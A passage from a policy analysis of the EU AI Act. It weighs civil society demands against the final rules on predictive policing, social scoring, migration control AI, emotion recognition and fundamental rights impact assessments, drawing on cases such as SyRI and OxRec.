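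The coalition's November 2021 statement, which Statewatch published in full, called for a ban on police and criminal justice authorities using AI to make "predictions, profiles or risk assessments for the purpose of predicting crimes". This wording covers risk scores as well as predictive policing. In March 2022, 45 organisations, including two European lawyers' associations, repeated the demand in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* and explicitly applied it to areas as well as people. They argued that discrimination is so ingrained in policing that all such systems will reinforce it, though they did not demonstrate this in their statement. If they are right, no data quality requirement could make these systems acceptable.

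In June 2023 MEPs put a broad ban into Parliament's negotiating position. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) would have prohibited assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, and predicting criminal or administrative offences, based on profiling, personal characteristics or past criminal behaviour. MEPs took much of the ban's wording from the Commission's high-risk list. The ban would have covered OxRec but perhaps not heat maps, because it dealt with risk assessments of people and mentioned location only as a characteristic of a person.

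Negotiators kept the ban on predictive policing in the December 2023 deal but narrowed it. They removed past criminal behaviour, location and administrative offences from its text, and added the word "solely" and an exception for systems that support a human assessment. The result is closer to the weaker of the European Parliament's two positions from 2021. Parliament approved the final Act by 523 votes to 46.

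### What Article 5(1)(d) covers

Article 5(1)(d) bans selling or using an AI system to estimate how likely a natural person is to commit a criminal offence, if the estimate is "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of the person's personality traits and characteristics. The Commission's guidelines explain how the Commission interprets each element, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

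The ban covers only predictions about natural persons, meaning human beings, so the police may still use AI to predict fraud by companies. It applies when software compares an individual with a group profile, such as one of past terrorists, because that amounts to profiling the individual. The offence must be criminal, which excludes petty traffic offences and some tax irregularities. A government cannot avoid the ban by calling a crime an administrative offence, because the Court of Justice decides for itself what counts as criminal.

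Profiling, as in the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Recital 42 of the Act gives examples of characteristics, such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Because of the word "solely", the ban does not apply if the assessment also rests on something else. The Commission wants any such element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that the police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token input.

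The exception covers systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity. That assessment must already rest on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity, so an officer who merely approves a name the software suggests does not meet the condition. Normally, the officer will already have a reasonable suspicion before using the software.

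Private companies can also break the ban, for instance by making predictions on behalf of the police. The ban does not cover a company that screens its customers only to protect its own business.

### A heat map, a list of names and a reoffending score

The AI Act neither bans neighbourhood heat maps nor classes them as high-risk. In the European Commission's example, software scores areas of a city using past crime rates and street maps, and the police use the scores to decide where to patrol. The software does not assess individuals, so the ban in Article 5(1)(d) does not apply. *Law Enforcement*, a help page from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also places such maps outside the high-risk category. The Act's data quality requirements therefore do not apply to the systems most exposed to the feedback loop. If the police use an area's score to assess a person who lives there, the Commission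 treats the system as person-based, and the ban may apply.

It is a prohibited practice for police to compile a list of likely offenders from personal characteristics alone. The Commission gives the example of predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It also considers the ban likely to cover a police department that rates children's risk of future violence partly by the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents, and then registers and monitors the children.

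The answer is less certain if the list also draws on criminal records. A conviction is an objective and verifiable fact, but it concerns an old crime, and the Act does not specify that the facts must concern the offence the police are trying to predict. A conviction is also personal data, so ranking people by their records could still count as profiling alone. Such a list is probably high-risk rather than prohibited. Negotiators removed past criminal behaviour from Parliament's ban and kept it in the high-risk list. The AI Act Service Desk also gives an example of a high-risk system that looks for suspects when a child is missing, by analysing the movements and past crimes of registered sex offenders nearby. It says the ban does not apply because the system relies on past criminal behaviour and other verifiable facts.

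A reoffending score that includes past convictions is a high-risk system, whether police, probation officers, prisons or criminal courts use it. The Commission reasons that facts already link the person to a crime, since the person has been convicted or is detained on suspicion. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission put draft guidelines on high-risk systems out for consultation in May 2026, so these classifications are not final.

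The reasoning is weakest for pre-trial detention. In the Commission's example, a judge uses a tool trained on the criminal histories of other people in similar cases, along with factors such as age group, social behaviour, income and employment. Some of these factors closely resemble the characteristics in recital 42, and the defendant may be innocent. The facts behind the accusation concern only the alleged offence, so the prediction of a future offence still depends just as much on how other people behaved, which is what the signatories objected to.

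Still, the high-risk requirements are the sort of limit the signatories wanted here, but they will take time to have any effect. If the Dutch probation service repairs OxRec and resumes using it before December 2027, it could run the tool until August 2030 without meeting the requirements.

### The dispute over "solely"

In their April 2024 assessment, published by Amnesty International, EDRi and its allies called predictive policing "only partially banned" and feared that the loopholes would make the remaining uses look legitimate. The most obvious loophole is the word "solely" in Article 5(1)(d). Almost any police force that wants to predict offending has arrest or conviction records it can add, so on this view the article mostly bans systems that police can easily do without, such as those that rely only on nationality and type of car.

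The case for a narrow ban starts from situations in which the police already have facts about a crime. In one of the Commission's examples, they suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because both took part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. Software then combines number plate data on the suspects' cars with forecasts of where crime is likely. Parliament's version of the ban might have prohibited this, and it would probably have prohibited the search for the missing child, which relies on past criminal behaviour. Courts also cannot avoid prediction. A judge deciding on pre-trial detention may have to consider whether the defendant will offend again, and without a score must guess unaided. The coalition's call for a ban leaves open the empirical question of whether judges do this more accurately or more fairly than a tested tool.

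These are good reasons to allow software in an investigation that already has suspects, and perhaps in court, but they do not justify ranking people with old convictions when there is no sign of a new crime. The legislators could have required facts about the particular offence under investigation or in preparation, which would have allowed the robbery and missing-child cases and forbidden the list. They wrote "a criminal activity" instead, and the critics are right that this gives the police wide discretion.

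The Act also relies heavily on the people who use these systems to notice when the output is wrong. But probation staff used OxRec in their advice to prosecutors and judges for more than seven years before the inspectorate reported the swapped formulas.

Outsiders will struggle to find such errors. Police forces must register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database, and they do not have to publish summaries of their fundamental rights impact assessments. The coalition also criticised a filter that lets providers decide that their own systems are not high-risk. The filter matters less for crime prediction, because providers cannot use it for systems that profile people.

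National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, none had announced any action under its bans by early 2026. In the Netherlands, scrutiny has come from the justice inspectorate, journalists and members of parliament. In January 2025 two MPs questioned the government about Preselect Recidive, an algorithm that predicts reoffending by young people, after the investigative outlet Follow the Money called it unreliable (Kathmann, Mutluer and Struycken, *Vragen van de leden Kathmann en Mutluer*, 2025). In its examples, the Commission classifies a reoffending score for young people in police detention as high-risk, which suggests that the ban would not stop the police from scoring young suspects in this way.

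## Migration control, welfare benefits and social scoring

Border guards and benefits offices also use software to score people, usually without suspecting them of a crime. The signatories of the January 2021 letter asked for a ban or moratorium at the border, but only legal restrictions in welfare. The EU instead banned some of the scoring that a benefits office might do, but no use of AI specific to migration control.

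### Lie detection and profiling of migrants

The signatories' first example was software that supposedly detects when people applying to enter Europe are lying. The best-known case is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer describes in *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). In its pilot, people answered an animated border guard's questions before travelling. Software analysed their nonverbal behaviour, including tiny movements, and could produce a score for whether they were lying.

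EDRi and the other signatories said that such tools, and the voice analysis meant to catch deception in English tests, "lack credible scientific basis". If they are right, safeguards such as good data and careful documentation would help little, because they cannot make a tool detect something it does not measure. Outsiders have had trouble checking whether the tools work. When the politician Patrick Breyer sued for the project's documents, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the project partners' commercial interests justified limiting disclosure.

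The signatories named no particular system when discussing profiling and facial recognition in migration procedures such as deportation. They relied mainly on the imbalance of power between a migrant and the state, since someone whose right to stay depends on an official is in no position to refuse a facial scan or challenge a profiling score.

The letter proposed a ban or moratorium on all "automated technologies in border and migration control" until they had been independently assessed. Read literally, this would have halted not only lie detectors but also passport gates and software that spots forged visas. A moratorium limited to tools that judge a person's honesty or intentions would have been easier to defend.

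### High-risk rules instead of a moratorium

The Commission's proposal classed AI used in migration control as high-risk, and the legislators kept that classification. Annex III of the Act lists four uses: using lie detectors and similar tools, assessing the risk a traveller poses, helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and detecting or identifying people. According to Brouwer, the EU's data protection authorities had urged the legislators to ban lie detectors altogether.

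The examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* closely resemble those in the letter. In one, software at an airport analyses a traveller's answers and body language and gives the border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator". In another, a consulate analyses applicants' voices during visa interviews. Both uses are classed as high-risk rather than banned.

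A consulate may use software that relies on "nationality and similar proxies" to rank visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying. The Service Desk would treat this as prohibited only if it amounted to social scoring. Police who predicted crime from nationality alone would break the ban on crime prediction, so the Act protects suspects from this kind of inference better than it protects visa applicants. Other EU law provides some of the missing protection. Brouwer points to a Court of Justice ruling on airline passenger data that barred the use of self-learning systems to determine risk profiles.

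Software that forecasts migration flows without assessing identifiable people is not high-risk. EDRi and its allies objected to this in their April 2024 analysis, published by Amnesty International, because authorities can use forecasts to intercept people on their way. The Act may be stricter on some other tools than critics feared. Brouwer wrote that software for extracting data from phones and recognising dialects was not high-risk, but the Service Desk classes such software as high-risk if it produces evidence that officials rely on in an asylum case. It exempts a tool that extracts a phone's location data without interpreting it. The EU's asylum agency is developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from their speech, according to Statewatch's *Cop out*.

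The high-risk rules do not provide the independent assessment that the signatories wanted. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use assessed by outside bodies. The developer of a visa-scoring tool therefore certifies its own product. Supervisory authorities can consult the register of migration systems, but, as with police systems, it is closed to the public, including migrants, their lawyers and journalists.

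In recital 33 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the legislators gave one reason for leaving border authorities room to act. Police, border and asylum officials should be able to identify someone who refuses to give their identity, or cannot prove it, without first seeking authorisation under the Act. This is a reasonable argument for checking the face of a person at a counter against a database, but not for using lie detectors or risk scores. A more general defence of such software is that governments have to decide every application somehow, and an official without software must rely on personal impressions. That defence works only if the software is more accurate than the official, and the signatories wanted someone independent to establish that first.

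EDRi and its allies concluded that none of the Act's bans "meaningfully apply" to migration, which overstates the law. Brouwer identifies at least four that may matter there, including the ban on crime prediction, which limits how a state may justify refusing entry on security grounds. But the coalition is right that the legislators wrote no ban with migrants in mind, and that they exempted migration authorities from several transparency rules. They also weakened a safeguard against mistaken identity. Normally two trained people must confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for migration control on the ground that it is disproportionate.

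### The delay for the EU's migration databases

The Act's latest compliance deadline applies to AI in the EU's large databases on travellers and migrants. These databases include the Visa Information System, the asylum database Eurodac, and ETIAS, which screens visitors who do not need a visa. Under Article 111(1), AI components in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply.

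The 2026 amendment did not change this paragraph of the article, though it rewrote the next one, on other existing systems. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), which the Future of Privacy Forum updated after the amendment, still gives the same date.

The coalition feared that the delay would give authorities "plenty of time to normalise" surveillance technology. However, other existing systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, so the databases get only five months more. The proposal was more lenient and would have exempted existing components indefinitely unless a change in the underlying laws significantly altered them.

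Brouwer also suggests that the ban on live identification will not apply to these databases until 2031. This seems mistaken. Article 111(1), as quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, begins "Without prejudice to the application of Article 5", so the bans already apply.

The effect of the delay depends on how much AI the databases use by August 2027. ETIAS compares applicants' details with indicators of irregular migration, security and health risks, and officials then examine any match by hand. Brouwer found in 2024 that this process did not yet involve AI, although eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, had suggested using AI to find suspicious applications. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA is now building tools to profile travellers.

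### SyRI and the Polish profiles

The signatories' main welfare example was SyRI ("system risk indication"), which Dutch authorities used to combine records from different public bodies on people's work, taxes, property, debts and benefits, among other things. The software compared these records with a risk model and flagged people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The authorities applied it to particular, mostly poor neighbourhoods, so it examined many residents whom nobody had suspected.

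A group of organisations and citizens sued the state. One was the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, which later signed the January letter. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it. But the state had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check how SyRI worked, and the law did not require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them. The judges found that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The government did not appeal.

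Polish labour offices used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. The government abandoned the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found it unconstitutional.

Existing law had therefore stopped both systems before the signatories wrote their letter. But the SyRI legislation had been in force since 2014, and claimants had to bring a major lawsuit to end it. A rule that applies before an authority starts using a system would protect people earlier, which is a reason to add new rules as well as enforce existing law better.

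### The ban on social scoring

The Commission's proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. Gross explained that people cannot avoid dealing with the state, which has a monopoly on certain services and much more power than they do. The ban left out employers and private schools, although the signatories had complained about social scoring of workers and students.

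The Council's presidency extended the ban on social scoring to private actors in its first compromise text, dated 29 November 2021. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) states that the presidency based the draft on discussions among governments and written comments by 18 member states. The coalition published its call for a full ban a day later, so that statement cannot have caused the change, though earlier lobbying may have contributed. The legislators kept the extension in the Act and dropped the proposal's condition that the score measure a person's "trustworthiness".

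Article 5(1)(c) now covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Selling or using such a system is illegal if the score leads to worse treatment that meets at least one of two tests:

- The treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated.
- The treatment is unjustified, or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

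The European Commission's guidelines illustrate the first test with a welfare agency that uses behaviour on social platforms or a spouse's nationality to estimate the risk of fraud. Their example for the second is a municipality that withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents, partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

The ban on social scoring is harder to avoid than the one on crime prediction. It applies even when the score is only one reason for the treatment, provided it plays a sufficiently important role, so an authority cannot avoid the ban simply by having an official add an assessment. Singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough to count as worse treatment. If a supervisory authority investigates, the developer and the user must each show that the scoring is legitimate.

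### Low water use and housing benefit

In 2021, Gross gave national officials a harder example, in which a social security service uses AI to judge whether housing benefit recipients are committing fraud, and the determining factor is low water consumption during certain months. He counted this as prohibited. The rationale for such a system is that a person who claims benefit for a flat but lives elsewhere will use little water at the flat.

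The service probably meets the general conditions, because it classifies people using several months of data about how they live, and they can lose their benefit as a result.

The first test is less clear. A water company records consumption to send bills, and few customers expect a benefits office to use the figures to judge their honesty. But the Commission's guidelines describe data as unrelated when it has "no apparent connection" with the purpose of the evaluation, and water use is connected with whether anyone lives in a flat.

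The second test gives a stronger reason for a ban. Low water consumption has many innocent explanations, such as a hospital stay, a long visit to family or thrift, so stopping someone's housing benefit mainly because of it would be unjustified. If the service also used other evidence and only wrote to ask whether the person still lived there, the treatment might well be proportionate. Gross's example is therefore less clear-cut than he suggested, because whether the treatment is justified depends on how much weight the water data carries and what the service does with the result.

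Ordinary eligibility scoring remains legal, so a benefits office may use AI to assess whether an applicant qualifies based on income, rent and household size. It may also look for fraud in lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit. AI that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits is high-risk, and people significantly affected by a decision will have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

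A system can move from one category to the other because of the data it uses and how harsh the consequences are. The Commission describes a tax authority that looks for child benefit fraud using low income, dual nationality and social behaviour, stops many families' payments and demands repayment. The Commission considers that this example, which resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, meets both tests. Income alone would be a relevant factor for many benefits.

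It is uncertain whether the ban would have stopped SyRI. The system drew on data from many areas of life, which suggests it would have failed the first test. However, recital 31 protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose under EU and national law, and the Commission gives particular weight to laws that specify which data are relevant. The law behind SyRI listed its categories of data. The Commission adds that the national law must comply with EU law, so a court would have to decide much the same question of proportionality as the judges in The Hague did. In such a case, the Act would add a supervisory authority and possible fines, but perhaps little to the substance of the law.

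The Commission's approach to refugee camps shows how much the ban's scope depends on which data counts as relevant. The Commission thinks the ban may apply to a system that uses cameras and motion sensors to predict which residents will abscond. But it allows authorities to use data on residents' "behavioural compliance" when deciding on resettlement or employment, because it considers that data relevant. Many people would dispute that obeying camp rules should affect where a refugee may live.

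### Emotions at work and at the border

The signatories complained that employers and schools monitored people intensively and limited their autonomy. The Act addresses this most specifically in Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover performance monitoring in general, and the Commission accepts that employers may use AI to evaluate staff for specific, lawful purposes.

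Police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, which is classed as high-risk. EDRi and its allies saw this as a sign that the EU was willing to test the most intrusive technology on the most marginalised people. The legislators' reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education support at least part of this criticism. In recital 44 they cite doubts about the science and the imbalance of power in those settings. The science is no better at a border crossing, and an asylum seeker has even less power over an official than an employee has over an employer. Security is a weak reason to use an unreliable tool, though it might justify using a reliable one despite that imbalance.

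The legislators widened the proposal's two bans on manipulating behaviour, an issue the signatories had stressed as crucial. The bans now cover deceptive as well as subliminal techniques, people made vulnerable by poverty, and significant financial harm. They still require that a system materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so they are difficult to apply to the gradual threat to "collective democracy" that the signatories also feared.

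### Who took part in making the law

The signatories' last demand was that marginalised and affected communities have a say. Organisations representing some of these communities campaigned on the law, and people from disability, migration and digital rights groups coordinated their positions and lobbied throughout the negotiations. They claim some successes, such as the duty of public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems, the accessibility requirements for people with disabilities, and the fundamental rights impact assessment.

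They had no formal role in the process, however. In EDRi's *Packed with loopholes* (2024), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and its partners complain that they had little opportunity to contribute, particularly in the Council and in its negotiations with Parliament, while companies, police and security services had great influence. They were competing with those groups and give no figures, so this claim about influence needs some caution. Their complaint about secrecy is easier to confirm, because the Council marked its November 2021 compromise text "LIMITE", which restricts distribution, even though the text contained changes to the bans on social scoring and live face recognition.

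Participation after the law's adoption depends partly on the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which public authorities and certain private users must carry out before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The coalition wanted them to consult outsiders, including the people affected, but that requirement was removed late in the negotiations. Recital 96 suggests only that users could involve such groups where appropriate.

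A benefits office can therefore assess a fraud-detection system without consulting any claimants. It must list the risks and explain what it will do if they occur, but the coalition points out that Article 27 does not explicitly require it to decide whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them. If consulted, claimants might notice things that officials miss, such as an innocent reason for using little water, though the office could still ignore what they say.

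The 2026 amendment makes the assessment easier to complete. Users may reuse parts of their data protection impact assessments, and the Commission's AI Office must develop a questionnaire template to help them. The legislators did not restore the duty to consult.
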